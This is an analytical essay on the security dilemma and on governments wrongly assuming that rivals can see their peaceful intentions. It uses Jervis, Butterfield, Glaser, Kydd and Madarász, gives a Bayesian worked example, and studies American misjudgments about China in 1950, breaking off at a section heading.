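# Assuming That an Adversary Can See One's Peaceful Intentions

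## What does it mean to assume that an adversary can see one's good intentions?

A government makes the assumption of evident intentions when it plans no attack and believes that its rival can see this or must already know it. For example, a state hears rumours of raids and moves two divisions to its frontier to guard the mountain passes. Its ministers want nothing on the other side. When the neighbour calls up its reserves a week later, the ministers are baffled, because they assume the neighbour knows it isn't being threatened. But the neighbour has seen only the divisions, and the order to hold the passes and go no further is in a safe in the ministers' own capital.

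Scholars of international relations usually treat this mistake as part of a larger problem, the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. Robert Jervis (2001) explains how it works in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* No authority enforces agreements between states, so each protects itself. The forces that protect it usually also enable it to threaten others, who respond with arms and alliances of their own and come to see the first state as hostile. Good intentions do not remove the problem, because a state that is certain its neighbour is peaceful today cannot be certain it will be peaceful in ten years, and cannot make a binding promise about its own future intentions either.

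In *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, Booth and Wheeler (2008) trace the uncertainty to two sources. The first is that weapons are ambiguous. A shield looks defensive on its own, but it can support an attack when carried with a sword. When the George W. Bush administration proposed missile defences against Iran and North Korea, critics answered that the same defences could one day support a disarming first strike by American nuclear missiles. The second source is what philosophers call the other minds problem, which here means that one group of decision-makers can never fully know what another is thinking.

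The security dilemma can arise without anyone being mistaken. A government may know that sending its divisions will frighten the neighbour, regret this, and send them anyway. But a government that assumes its intentions are evident does not expect the move to frighten anyone, so it does not notice that it has a choice to make. It may then skip precautions that would have been easy to take.

How much harm follows depends on what the rival wants. A security-seeking state wants to keep what it has and would not attack if it felt safe. A greedy state wants gains at others' expense even when it is safe. The spiral model explains how two security-seeking states can become enemies, as each reads the other's defensive moves as hostile and answers in kind. The deterrence model applies to greedy states and holds that an aggressor attacks because it doubts the defender's strength or resolve. In *Deterrence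 and Perception* (1982), Jervis describes deterrence as a comparison the rival makes. The rival holds back when V < p × C, where V is what it expects to gain by acting, p is the chance of punishment and C is the severity of that punishment, all as the rival perceives them.

The models imply opposite policies for the same facts. British ministers in the mid-1930s, unsure what the new Nazi government wanted, could confront German rearmament and risk inflaming German nationalism, or accept it and risk letting Germany get ahead in an arms race. Theory did not settle such arguments during the Cold War either. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, argued that spiral theorists and deterrence theorists disagreed mainly about Soviet intentions, and he complained that the spiral theorists offered little or no evidence that the Soviet Union was basically content with the status quo. The distinction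 between security-seeking and greedy states is also rough. Few states are wholly satisfied, and some expand because they think it is the only way to be safe. Jervis's 2001 article cites a minister of Catherine the Great who held that "that which stops growing begins to rot".

### From Butterfield to Jervis

The assumption that an adversary can see one's good intentions is a second-order belief, meaning a belief about the adversary's beliefs. "Our neighbour knows we are not hostile" is a belief of this kind, whereas "Our neighbour is hostile" is a belief about the neighbour.

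The Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield described early on how such beliefs go wrong. In a lecture at the University of Notre Dame, published in 1950 as *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, he argued that people in the middle of a war see only the enemy's sins. Long afterwards, he said, the historian often finds a clash between "one half-right that was perhaps too wilful" and another that was perhaps too proud, with a predicament behind them both.

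In his 1951 book *History and Human Relations*, Butterfield calls this condition "Hobbesian fear", after Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who wrote about life without a common government. You feel your own fear of the other party vividly, Butterfield writes, but "you cannot enter into the other man's counter-fear", or even see why he should be nervous. You are sure of your own goodwill, and all you ask of him is some assurance that you will be safe. He doesn't know this, because "he cannot see the inside of your mind".

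So each side knows its own intentions directly but has only outward evidence of the other's, and each forgets that the other is in the same position. Butterfield thought it "never possible" to keep this properly in mind, which seems too strong, since he evidently did so himself. Booth and Wheeler compare him with John Herz, who coined the term "security dilemma" at about the same time. Herz attributed the problem to a structure of "kill or perish" between groups, while Butterfield attributed it to people's inability to grasp how their own peaceful motives might look from outside. Butterfield considered that inability inescapable, but because it is a failure of understanding, effort might reduce it.

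A reviewer in The Spectator's *Reviews of the Week* found Butterfield charitable almost to excess and reminded him that the power of bad men is never negligible. This is a fair criticism of his picture of war, which shows two well-disposed peoples in a deadlock and largely leaves out greedy states. It does not affect his claim about what peaceful governments fail to notice.

Jervis turned that claim into a testable proposition. The twelfth of his fourteen hypotheses of 1968 is that when actors do not try to conceal their intentions, "they tend to assume that others accurately perceive these intentions". He adds that they rarely suspect that others may be reacting to a much less favourable image than the one they think they are projecting. The condition about concealment matters because a government that has not hidden its intentions can easily assume that its rival has seen them, and then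 treat the rival's alarm as a sign of bad faith.

His sixth hypothesis suggests one way the slide happens. People who have spent a long time on a plan tend to think its message will be clear to others, because they know what to look for. Jervis took his example from George Quester's study of bombing in the first eighteen months of the Second World War. Germany, and to a lesser extent Britain, wanted to keep limits on targets. Each knew its own limits and the reasons for apparent exceptions, such as the German attack on Rotterdam, and wrongly assumed that the other side understood them too. Psychologists describe a similar error in individuals, called the illusion of transparency, in which people overestimate how well others can read their thoughts and feelings.

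All this was still conjecture backed by illustrations, because Jervis did not count how often leaders correctly judge whether others can see their intentions. In 1982 he stated the claim more flatly, writing that statesmen know other governments' intentions are hard to read, yet "generally believe that their own intentions" are clear, especially when those intentions are not expansionist. As a result, they rarely look at their own actions from the adversary's perspective, and they hold their second-order beliefs with much more confidence than the evidence warrants. He remarked that one would expect every government to have an office for reconstructing its rival's view of the world, but he mentioned only one attempt, by Britain in the Second World War.

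The same essay describes a version of the error in which leaders wrongly assume that an adversary can see their resolve, rather than their peacefulness. Many of Japan's leaders in 1941 expected the United States to fight a limited war over East Asia and then settle. Hitler expected Britain and France to stop fighting once he had beaten Poland. Leaders in London and Washington, on Jervis's account, were so familiar with their own outlook that they assumed the enemy knew it too, so they made little effort to explain that they would go on fighting after early defeats. Overestimating how well an adversary understands one's intentions can therefore contribute to a deterrence failure against a greedy state as well as to a spiral between two frightened ones.

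### The strong form, the weak form and their neighbours

The strong form of the assumption is that the rival knows one's intentions are peaceful without being told. The ministers with the two divisions send no message, because it does not occur to them that there is anything to explain. The weak form is that the rival will believe this once told. In that case, the ministers send an ambassador to say that the troops are there for the passes, and consider the matter settled.

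The strong form fails because intentions are invisible. The weak form fails because a state planning an attack would send the same ambassador with the same message. Jervis notes that states caught in a security dilemma may also suspect that a friendly gesture is meant to make them lower their guard. Even a rival that believes the message learns only about the sender's present intentions. Booth and Wheeler conclude that a peaceful state can never fully convey its intent, because other states know that the worst is possible. A government that offers reassurance (words or acts meant to convince a rival that one will not attack) holds the weak form only if it expects that saying it is peaceful will be enough. Many governments offer reassurance because they doubt that the rival trusts them.

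Writers often confuse this mistake with mirror-imaging, which means assuming that a rival weighs costs and benefits as one does oneself. The standard example is Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who tried to appease Hitler. Jervis quotes the historian Hugh Trevor-Roper's line about him: "If Chamberlain wanted peace, so must Hitler". If this portrait is accurate, Chamberlain was wrong about what Hitler wanted, whereas a government that assumes its own intentions are evident is wrong about what the rival thinks *it* wants. A government can make the second error without the first, by regarding a rival as alien, ruthless and indifferent to casualties while still taking for granted that he knows he is in no danger.

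Ignorance about a rival is different from assuming that it can see one's peaceful intentions. American officials in the 1960s misjudged how much North Vietnam valued reunification, so they threatened it with a long and punishing war that it turned out to be willing to fight. They could have made this mistake even if they had understood perfectly how Hanoi saw them. Ignorance is also easier to manage when a government is aware of it, because ministers can ask what the neighbour thinks, or move one division instead of two. Ministers who make the assumption believe they already know what the neighbour thinks, so they see no need to ask.

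### Harmless by whose standard?

Adversaries would not always get on if they understood each other, though the discussion so far may suggest that they would. A state's intentions may be benign only by its own standards, and a rival may understand them correctly and still stand to lose.

Suppose the mountain passes carry most of the neighbour's trade. The ministers intend no attack, but they do intend to control the passes, which they regard as ordinary prudence. If the neighbour mobilises in response, it has not misread their intentions.

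Britain before the First World War shows how hard it is for a country to see this in its own policy. In 1907 Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office wrote a memorandum that called for containing Germany as a threat to British security. Thomas Sanderson, a former head of the office, replied that to a foreigner reading the British press the empire must look like "some huge giant sprawling all over the globe", with gouty fingers and toes, which nobody could approach "without eliciting a scream". According to Jervis, few of Sanderson's countrymen could be persuaded to agree. Jervis concludes that defending one's vital interests can look to others like refusing them any chance to increase their influence. A German who saw British policy that way could have understood British aims quite well and disliked them, without imagining any plan to attack Germany.

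Jervis offers a way to tell the two situations apart. He says that in a true security dilemma, much of the conflict would disappear if each side could discern the other's motives or read its archives. If a rival would stand down after reading the minutes of every cabinet meeting, the trouble was a misread intention. If it would still object, the two sides have a real conflict of interest, which clarity will not remove. He also describes a middle case, the "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in return for safety but cannot both have it, for instance because each feels secure only with the larger army. In that case, the conflict would continue even if each government learned from the minutes that the other was sincere.

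Whether a motive looks offensive or defensive can depend on how far back one traces it. On the evidence Jervis relied on, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to press the United States over West Berlin, which makes his motive look offensive. But his reasons for caring so much about West Berlin were defensive, since he wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands and to shore up East Germany.

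### How to tell whether a leader held the assumption

A leader who did not want the war that broke out did not necessarily assume that the enemy knew this, though it is easy to conclude so afterward. His conduct alone cannot establish that he did, since the same silence or troop movement can follow from quite different beliefs. Four kinds of evidence would help, but each could have an explanation that does not involve the assumption, which needs to be ruled out.

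- The leader offered no reassurance, though he had the means and the time. This points to the strong form. But he may have kept quiet for fear that a conciliatory message would look weak, or because he did not care whether the rival was frightened.
- The reaction surprised him. Surprise is most telling when it concerns the rival's motive ("why would they think that?"). A leader can also be surprised by the timing or the size of a response whose cause he understood perfectly well.
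- He dismissed the rival's protests as pretence. Someone convinced that the other side knows the truth has to explain its complaints somehow, and propaganda is the obvious explanation. Sometimes it is also the correct one, so this sign needs independent evidence that the fear was real.
- His private records match his public words. Any government will say in public that its aims are plain to all. It means more when the same thing appears in a diary, or in minutes that nobody expected the rival to see.

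Private papers are the strongest evidence of the four, but they can still be hard to interpret. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, warns that historians usually have to infer a statesman's views from conflicting evidence and separate what he believed from what he wanted others to think he believed. He gives the example of the well-known gloomy predictions that Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, and Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, made on the eve of the First World War. It is unclear whether either prediction reflected its author's considered judgment. Some leaders form a settled view only later, to fit what they have already done, so memoirs are poor evidence and papers dated before the rival's reaction are much better. The rival's records have limits too, because a state's intentions may be impossible to establish even when all the records are open.

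Leaders can also hold this assumption with more or less confidence. A leader who thought the rival would probably understand, and was wrong, may have taken a reasonable risk. Documents can sometimes show whether he considered that he might be wrong, and much depends on them in the case of the American advance in 1950 toward the Yalu, the river between Korea and China. If an adviser had warned that the neighbour would take fright, and the minister had written his reasons for going ahead anyway in the margin, that would be strong evidence that he didn't make the assumption, because he knew how his move would look and accepted the risk.

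## How does the assumption turn a defensive move into a quarrel?

Call the ministers' state A and its neighbour B. A has sent its two divisions to the frontier without explanation because it thinks B knows they are defensive. B cannot know this, so it has called up its reserves.

So far both sides have spent some money but have not quarrelled. The quarrel begins when A tries to explain why B mobilised. B might be afraid, or it might want something. A believes that B knows it is in no danger, so A rules out fear and concludes that B is greedy. A then sends two more divisions, this time against a neighbour it considers hostile, which gives B more reason to worry than it had at the start.

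Leaders seem prone to this conclusion. Jervis observes in his 1988 article that when another state does something unexpected and unwelcome, decision-makers usually think they have misread its motives rather than the situation it faced. Here B faced A's two divisions, which A has already decided could not have mattered.

The political scientist Charles Glaser describes almost the same sequence in a footnote about democracies in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997). Some scholars think that a rival can read a democracy's motives, because a democracy debates its policies in public and could hardly fake the whole debate. Glaser considers a democracy that wrongly believes its rival can read its motives. It does not moderate its arms programme, because it thinks the programme frightens nobody. When the rival responds, the democracy concludes that the rival is greedier than it had thought, since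 it supposes that the rival "knew that a response was unnecessary". Glaser gives the logic but no historical case. Public debate does carry some information about motives, so A may have good reasons for thinking that B can see A's motives.

When both sides build up their arms, neither need end up less safe. If B's reserves offset A's divisions, the military balance is roughly where it was. Glaser makes this point against Jervis, whose account of the spiral explains why a state loses the advantage it gained from its first build-up, but not why it ends up worse off than before it began. For that to happen, something besides the military balance has to change, and in the story of A and B it is A's opinion of B.

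A then acts on that opinion. The standard advice for dealing with a greedy state, according to Glaser's *Fear Factor* (2024), is to strengthen one's military advantages, communicate resolve and weaken the other side by economic and political means. If B is only frightened, each of these will frighten it more. A's own aims may change too. Glaser pointed out in 1997 that a state that wants only security may come to see some use in expansion once it believes its neighbour is greedy. If that happens to A, B's fear of A becomes accurate. Game theorists would describe this change as a move from a Stag Hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better by competing whatever the other does.

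### The inference in numbers

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. It rests on the idea that evidence favours an explanation to the extent that you would expect to see it more if the explanation were true than if it were false.

Suppose A starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that B is greedy. A greedy B always arms. A security-seeking B arms with probability 0.1 if it is sure A is peaceful, perhaps because it has other neighbours to think about, and with probability 0.8 if it is in doubt about A.

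Imagine 100 neighbours that all look like B. Twenty are greedy, and all of them arm. The other eighty want only security. If A assumes that these eighty know they are safe, it expects only 8 of them to arm, for a total of 28 armed neighbours. So when A sees B arm, it puts the chance that B is greedy at 20 in 28, or 71%.

If A knows instead that its neighbours are in doubt, it expects 64 of the eighty to arm. That makes 84 armed neighbours, 20 of them greedy, and A's estimate rises only to 24%. As a formula, with q standing for the chance that a security-seeking B would arm:

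P(greedy, given that B arms) = (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × q)

A's reasoning is valid in both cases. A starts from the same 20%, sees the same mobilisation and does the same arithmetic. Only q differs, and q depends on what A believes about B's beliefs. If B were sure that A was peaceful, 71% would be the right answer.

Suppose A thinks B is as likely to be sure as to be in doubt. Then q is 0.45 and the estimate is 36%. The estimate rises by 12 percentage points from "B is in doubt" to even odds, and by another 36 from even odds to "B is sure." Most of the error therefore comes from being certain, or nearly certain, that the rival understands. A leader who thinks the rival will only probably understand makes a much smaller error.

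The gap widens if B arms a second time:

| What A believes about a security-seeking B | A's estimate that B is greedy after B arms once | After B arms twice |
|---|---|---|
| It is in doubt about A | 24% | 28% |
| It is as likely to be sure as in doubt | 36% | 43% |
| It is sure that A is peaceful | 71% | 96% |

In the middle row, A also learns about B's fears from the first mobilisation. Among the security-seeking neighbours that armed, eight in nine were in doubt, so A is less surprised when B arms again. In the bottom row, A cannot learn this because it has given B's fear a probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability from zero. If A knew that B was in doubt, it would have to see B arm seven times before concluding that B was probably greedy.

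Someone who reasons from correct assumptions should not expect new evidence to raise an estimate on average. If all the security-seeking neighbours are in doubt, 84 of the hundred arm and 16 do not. An A that understands this puts the chance that a neighbour is greedy at 24% for each of the 84 and zero for each of the 16, so its average estimate stays at 20%. An A that makes the assumption puts the chance at 71% for each of the 84, and its average rises to 60%, even though only 20 of the hundred neighbours are greedy.

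### What the example leaves out

These probabilities are invented, and the result is most sensitive to the 0.1 chance that a confident, security-seeking B arms for reasons of its own. If that chance were 0.3, A's estimate would reach 45% instead of 71%. If it were zero, a single mobilisation would prove that B was greedy. The starting estimate matters less to the comparison. If it were 5%, the two answers would be 34% and 6%, which are still far apart.

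In the example a greedy B always arms, so A can be certain that a B that does not arm is not greedy. A real aggressor might wait a while before arming. The example also treats every state as either greedy or insecure, though a state can be both. Finally, it holds B's doubts about A fixed between rounds. In practice A's reinforcements would deepen those doubts, so nearly every frightened B would arm again, and an observant A would learn even less from the second mobilisation than the table suggests.

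A also considers only two explanations, greed and fear, but leaders can think of others. They may suppose that someone is lying to the rival about them, as President Harry Truman claimed about China in 1950. A leader who supposes this can go on believing that his intentions are plain to anyone who looks, without concluding that the rival is greedy.

A more serious flaw in A's reasoning is that B can know A is peaceful and still be afraid. Glaser notes that a state motivated entirely by security might still choose war to become safer. To feel safe, B would therefore have to know both that A wants nothing from it and that A does not fear it. Even if B read the minutes of every meeting of A's cabinet and found no greed, it might find plenty of anxiety about B and reasonably keep its reserves where they were.

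### Overestimating what others know

The half-way case has a counterpart in economics. Kristóf Madarász, of the London School of Economics, has built a general model of what he calls information projection, in which people know that others may lack their private information but overestimate the chance that others have it.

Madarász (2012), in *Information Projection*, measures the bias with a single parameter between 0 and 1. Call it r. If I know something, and the true chance that you know it too is p, then I act as if the chance were

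(1 − r) × p + r

When r is 0, I correctly judge the chance that you know what I know, and when r is 1, I assume you know everything I know. In the example of A and B, the true chance that B can see A's intentions is zero, so A's perceived chance equals r, and the three rows of the table correspond to r = 0, r = 0.5 and r = 1. In the strong form of the assumption of evident intentions, r is 1 and the information is one's own peacefulness.

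In Madarász's dinner party example, Alex cooks either fish or meat for Tanya, and is as likely to be kind as selfish. If he is kind, he tries to serve what Tanya likes, but his only hint about her taste is wrong a third of the time. If he is selfish, he cooks what he likes himself. When the wrong dish arrives, a Tanya who understands how little Alex knows lowers her estimate that he is kind from 50% to 40%. A Tanya with r at 1 lowers it to zero, because she thinks a kind Alex would know her taste and would never have served that dish. She also overreacts to the right dish, raising her estimate to 67% when it should be 57%. These errors do not cancel out, and on average her estimate falls from 50% to 39%. A makes the same mistake in attributing B's mobilisation to ill will rather than to ignorance of A's intentions.

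In a later paper, *Projection Equilibrium* (Madarász, 2013), both parties have the bias. Judith and Paul are sitting at a bar. Each privately values a match with the other at some number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. Someone who makes a move loses c if the other isn't interested. If both are interested, it hardly matters who moves first. Without projection, people make a move when they value the match at more than √c. With projection of degree r, the threshold rises to √(c / (1 − r)). If c is 0.25, half of the interested people make a move when r is 0, about 29% when r is 0.5, and none when r is 0.75.

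Judith and Paul hold back because each thinks the other can probably tell that they are interested. Judith reasons that if Paul were interested too, he would know that he could approach her safely, so she may as well wait. When he doesn't approach, she concludes that he is not interested. Paul meanwhile reasons the same way about her. Two governments can get stuck like this over a withdrawal from the frontier, each waiting for a conciliatory gesture because it assumes the other could make one without risk.

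Repeating the encounter can make things worse. Madarász shows that for any r above zero, if the harm from a rebuff falls slowly enough from round to round, almost nobody may make a move and everyone may become nearly certain that the others are unwilling, even though they all want a match. This result assumes that people project afresh in each round. If A did so in the half-way case, forgetting what B's first mobilisation had taught it about B's fears, it would reach 55% after the second mobilisation instead of 43%.

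Nobody has measured how large r is for a government. Madarász draws his evidence mostly from individuals. In one experiment he cites, by Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, people estimated how many others could spot the difference between two pictures. The true figure was 20%. Some participants paid to see the answer first, and their estimates averaged 55%, against about 30% among people who had not seen it. The information made their estimates worse and lowered their earnings. A cabinet has advisers and intelligence services to correct such errors, but its members share private knowledge of their own intentions, so they may all overestimate how well an adversary knows them.

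There is also some evidence that people allow for this bias in others. In an experiment, Madarász, Danz and Wang, in *The Biases of Others*, found that people project their own information onto opponents but also expect opponents with different information to project onto them. If governments behave similarly, B might guess that A assumes its own peaceful intentions are obvious, and explain the mobilisation before A misreads it.

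### Would states that reason well quarrel anyway?

So far the trouble has come from A's false belief about what B knows. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, Kydd (1997) asks whether a spiral needs such an error. He models an arms race between two states that reason correctly from what they know. Neither is sure whether the other is greedy or what the other believes about it. Each also gathers its own imperfect intelligence, so some security-seeking states start out trusting and others fearful, and neither kind can tell which it is facing. The states choose whether to build arms, knowing that war may follow and that whoever strikes first will have an advantage. Without that advantage, two security seekers in the model would have no reason to fight.

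Kydd finds an equilibrium (a set of strategies that no player would gain by abandoning alone) in which trusting security seekers do not build up arms and everyone else does. A build-up therefore shows that the builder is not a trusting security seeker. The builder must be either greedy or afraid, and an observer should think greed more likely than before. Kydd concludes that escalation rationally provokes fear even when nobody is biased.

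The middle row of the table is the nearest equivalent. If half of the security-seeking neighbours trust A, then 36% is the correct estimate and A has made no mistake. Glaser, discussing Kydd's article, says that Jervis explored only the extreme case, in which bias leads a state to assume that the other side definitely feels secure. A spiral between two security-seeking states requires only a belief that the other side *might* feel secure.

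But uncertainty about motives does not raise suspicion by itself. Jervis argued in earlier work that states often cannot infer motives from military forces and therefore tend to assume the worst. Glaser calls that judgment logically flawed, because a state that has learned nothing new about its rival should not change its estimate. In the example, if every frightened B armed, as every greedy B does, and A knew that B was frightened, A would learn nothing from the mobilisation and its estimate would stay at 20%. Suspicion grows only when a greedy state is more likely to arm than a security-seeking one. Glaser adds that assuming the worst is poor policy anyway, since it can justify measures that are too provocative.

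In his 1968 article, Jervis argued that people who already believe a state is aggressive are being logical when they distrust its moves, and that nobody can interpret ambiguous evidence without some prior theory. Under Bayes' rule, too, the conclusion depends on the prior belief. This makes the assumption harder to identify in historical records, because a suspicious reading of a rival's mobilisation can come from a well-founded belief that the rival is greedy, a false belief that the rival feels safe, or both.

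In Kydd's model, a security seeker can sometimes show that it means no harm by holding back from building weapons. Kydd finds that weak states, and states for which arms races and wars are especially expensive, are the most likely to do this. Holding back is a costly signal, an act that a peaceful state is willing to take but an aggressive one is not. If A assumes that B already knows it is peaceful, A sees no reason to send such a signal.

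### Which part of the spiral needs a mistake?

*Three Types of Spirals*, Stephen Van Evera's notes for a course at MIT, distinguishes conflicts in which a state knows that it is threatening others from those in which it does not. When a state in a security dilemma knowingly frightens others because it sees no other way to be safe, Van Evera calls the result a tragedy, with no misperception involved.

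Van Evera contrasts it with two kinds of blunder. In the first, a state threatens its rival on purpose because it wrongly believes that threats make others give way. When the rival becomes more hostile, the state decides that its first threats were too mild and makes more. His examples of leaders who believed in such threats include Kaiser Wilhelm II and the American air force general Curtis LeMay. In the second, a state threatens its rival without realising it, because it misunderstands the rival's interests. It then regards the rival's response as unprovoked and retaliates.

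A makes this unwitting kind of mistake. Van Evera paraphrases the reasoning as "we are no threat to others", so others' warnings must be false. His category also covers causes other than assuming that one's intentions are evident. A state may threaten others unwittingly because it believes a whitewashed history of its past conduct and so does not know what grievances it has caused, or because it has never considered the other side's view. His examples include Russia on the eve of the Crimean War in 1853 and 1854 and the United States as it advanced to the Yalu. He gives each a line and cites no documents, so the examples suggest where to look for the mistake but are not evidence of what the leaders believed.

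Van Evera also mentions states that bully a rival because they think it cowardly. He expects spirals that begin this way to be slower, or not to happen, because the bully knows what it is doing and the rival's resistance shows that the rival is not cowardly. A gets no such correction, because if B arms, A takes this as confirmation that B is greedy and never reexamines its belief that B knows it is safe.

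Much of the spiral can happen without anyone being mistaken. B becomes alarmed and arms because it cannot see A's plans. A may even have good reason to become somewhat more suspicious of B, as Kydd's model shows. A's mistake is to overestimate the chance that B feels safe. In the example, that mistake accounts for the difference between 24% and 71% after one mobilisation, and between 28% and 96% after two. If A corrected this belief, it would think B was probably frightened and would have some reason to try to calm it. This would not guarantee peace, since B might still arm and A might still have to respond.

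## What did American leaders think China could see in 1950?

When North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950, the United States sent troops to defend the South under United Nations authority. By late November some of those troops had reached the Yalu, and roughly 300,000 Chinese soldiers had crossed it to fight them. President Truman complained that China had attacked even though his government had worked hard to convince Chinese leaders that they were in no danger.

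Ovodenko (2007), in *(Mis)interpreting Threats*, reconstructs what American officials thought at the time. He avoids memoirs and relies almost entirely on papers they wrote between 1 September and China's entry into the war. The officials often predicted what China would do but wrote much less about what China believed about them, so part of the case has to be inferred.

### From the Taiwan Strait to the 38th parallel

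On 27 June Truman ordered the US Seventh Fleet into the strait between mainland China and Taiwan, which Americans then called Formosa. Mao Zedong's Communists had won the Chinese civil war the year before, and Chiang Kai-shek's defeated Nationalists had retreated to the island. The fleet was there to prevent an attack on Formosa, but Truman also called on Chiang to stop his air and sea operations against the mainland, according to a White House paper in the Truman Library. He saw the order as a way to keep the peace between the two sides.

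Chinese leaders could see that the fleet was preventing them from ending their civil war. According to *The Chinese Intervention in Korea, 1950*, Cohen's study of the American intelligence record, they were preparing to invade Taiwan when the Korean War diverted them. They could also remember Truman's declaration in January, recounted by CFR, an American foreign-policy institute, that he would give Chinese forces on the island no military aid or advice. When he sent the fleet about six months later, someone in Beijing could reasonably have concluded that American assurances did not last.

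Truman does not seem to have seen it this way. In July he predicted that if Chiang's forces attacked the mainland, Beijing would regard this as merely an "unfriendly act". In September the CIA told him that Chinese propaganda was calling his Taiwan policy "aggression", but Ovodenko finds that neither the agency nor Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, saw how Beijing could view it that way. Acheson did turn down a Defense Department proposal to send Chiang more military supplies, because he feared antagonising Beijing, and he repeatedly asked the military to keep its bombers away from the Chinese and Soviet borders.

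On 27 August American aircraft attacked a rail terminal at Antung, on the Chinese side of the Yalu, and two days later China alleged another violation of its border. The Americans called such raids accidents. After further attacks in September, the Chinese chief of staff, Nieh Jung-chen, said that all signs pointed to an imminent American attack on the mainland. Acheson reported Nieh's words on 28 September. He also wrote that the United States had publicly reassured India and China by proposing a UN commission to investigate the bombing. Acheson saw the offer as evidence of good faith, but Beijing saw the country that had dropped the bombs proposing an inquiry by an organisation that had not admitted the Communist government.

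Major General Orvil Anderson publicly advocated a bigger war, against the Soviet bloc, and General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the UN forces, called for a greater commitment to Taiwan. The White House repudiated both. Anderson's superiors suspended him, MacArthur had to withdraw his statement, and Louis Johnson, the defense secretary, resigned at Truman's request after supporting a call for "preventive war". Officials in Washington could take this as proof that the government did not want such a war, but Chinese leaders could see that senior Americans kept proposing it and that MacArthur still had his command.

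In June the United States had set out to save South Korea, but by September its leaders wanted to unify the whole peninsula under an elected government. Acheson and the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that if UN troops stopped at the 38th parallel, the old boundary between North and South, the North could invade again once those troops had gone home. These leaders therefore saw unification as completing the defense of the South. Seen from China, the UN army was now preparing to abolish the communist state on China's border.

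MacArthur's landing at Inchon, behind the North Korean lines, on 15 September made an advance into North Korea a practical possibility. On 26 September Robert Hooker, of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, drafted a memorandum about how the advance would look, *Suggested Political Actions To Be Taken in the Event U.N. Troops Move* (Hooker, 1950). He argued that sending ground troops north would be imprudent, "if not genuinely provocative", unless the United States also did as much as it could to reassure the Soviet Union and China. He proposed making Korea neutral under an agreement that China itself would join. UN troops, but no American ones, would stay in Korea until the agreement was in place and the country had held elections. He also wanted the United States to insist that the Japanese peace treaty guarantee Japan's former enemies against renewed Japanese aggression.

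Hooker was asking for more than the public assurances Ovodenko describes. China would have been a party to the agreement and could have seen for itself whether the Americans had left. An unsigned note on the memorandum reads "Not considered by Staff". At about the same time, a State Department spokesman responded to Soviet interest in peace talks by asking for deeds rather than words.

Truman authorised the advance the next day. His fairly cautious instructions allowed MacArthur to go north only if neither the Soviet Union nor China had intervened and neither was expected to. The Joint Chiefs also told him to use only Korean ground troops along the Manchurian border, according to the US Army's official history, reproduced by Korean War Online. However, this was an internal instruction, like the order in the ministers' safe, and not a promise to China. On 29 September George Marshall, the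 new defense secretary, told MacArthur to feel "unhampered tactically and strategically" in going north, which Cohen thinks confused matters further.

### Zhou Enlai's warning

China and the United States had no reliable direct channel, so messages passed through third parties, mainly K. M. Panikkar, India's ambassador in Beijing. Many State Department officials distrusted him. His early reports were also not very alarming. Cohen calls the one that reached Washington on 21 September "surprisingly muted", and according to DVIDS, the US military's media service, Panikkar reported on 25 September that China apparently would not intervene.

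On the night of 2 October Zhou Enlai, China's premier and foreign minister, met Panikkar. The Chinese text is in the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950). Zhou told him that if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, China could not ignore it and would "take charge" of the matter. He wanted the fighting to stop at once and foreign troops to leave. He also called the American government unreliable and said it might not feel bound by an understanding among three foreign ministers that nobody would cross the parallel without UN approval. Panikkar pointed out that the Americans might cross within twelve hours, while his government needed eighteen to do anything useful. Zhou answered that this was the Americans' business.

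The warning reached Acheson's department promptly and in clear terms. On 5 October, Webb (1950), in *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, told American missions that China would send troops to defend North Korea if American forces crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. This is more specific than anything Zhou says in the Chinese text, so it is hard to argue that the Americans missed the threat because he was too vague.

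State Department officials disagreed about how seriously to take Zhou's warning. Alan Kirk, the ambassador in Moscow, called it a "ploy". Dean Rusk, who handled Asian affairs, thought it was little more than blackmail, and Acheson leaned the same way. U. Alexis Johnson, of the Northeast Asian office, thought Zhou was probably bluffing but advised sending only South Koreans north in case he was not. The Office of Chinese Affairs wrote that the threat "cannot safely be regarded as a bluff". Its head, O. Edmund Clubb, had told Rusk on 30 September that Chinese leaders might see the advance as "a serious threat to their regime".

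The doubters reasonably argued that a China that intended to stay out could have sent the same warning, hoping to stop the Americans without fighting. But the same reasoning applied to American statements. On 6 October, Henderson (1950), in *The Ambassador in India (Henderson) to the Secretary of State*, reported giving the Indian foreign ministry a written explanation of American policy in Korea. Other officials repeated at the United Nations that the United States wanted to confine the fighting to Korea. A government that planned to go on into Manchuria could have said the same things, and Zhou had already told Panikkar that he did not trust American promises.

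American troops were north of the 38th parallel by the second week of October. Anyone could also follow the bombing. In mid-October the American delegation sent the United Nations (1950) a communiqué announcing that American aircraft had extended their attacks to the 41st parallel, in the far north of Korea.

On 9 October Philip Jessup, an ambassador-at-large, wrote to Secretary of State Acheson that it was "reasonable to assume that the Chinese Communists fear" an invasion of Manchuria from North Korea. Alternatively, he thought, they might expect the Americans to engage China's armies in the north while Chiang landed in the south. This contradicted the assumption that the Chinese could see America's peaceful intentions. Ovodenko reports no reply from Acheson, so we do not know whether he disagreed, or agreed and thought the risk worth taking. Jessup's warning came late, since Cohen dates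 the Chinese leadership's apparent final decision to fight to 4 October.

Truman was worried enough to fly to Wake Island, in the Pacific, on 15 October, partly to ask MacArthur whether China or the Soviet Union would enter the war. MacArthur told him that the best time for intervention had passed. He said China could get no more than 50,000 or 60,000 men across the Yalu, and if they tried to reach Pyongyang, the North Korean capital, "there would be the greatest slaughter". Truman had asked about China's intentions, but MacArthur talked mostly about what would happen to its army. Cohen thinks large Chinese units had begun crossing the river a day or two before the meeting, while Ovodenko puts the crossing within the four days after it.

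### Why most officials expected China to stay out

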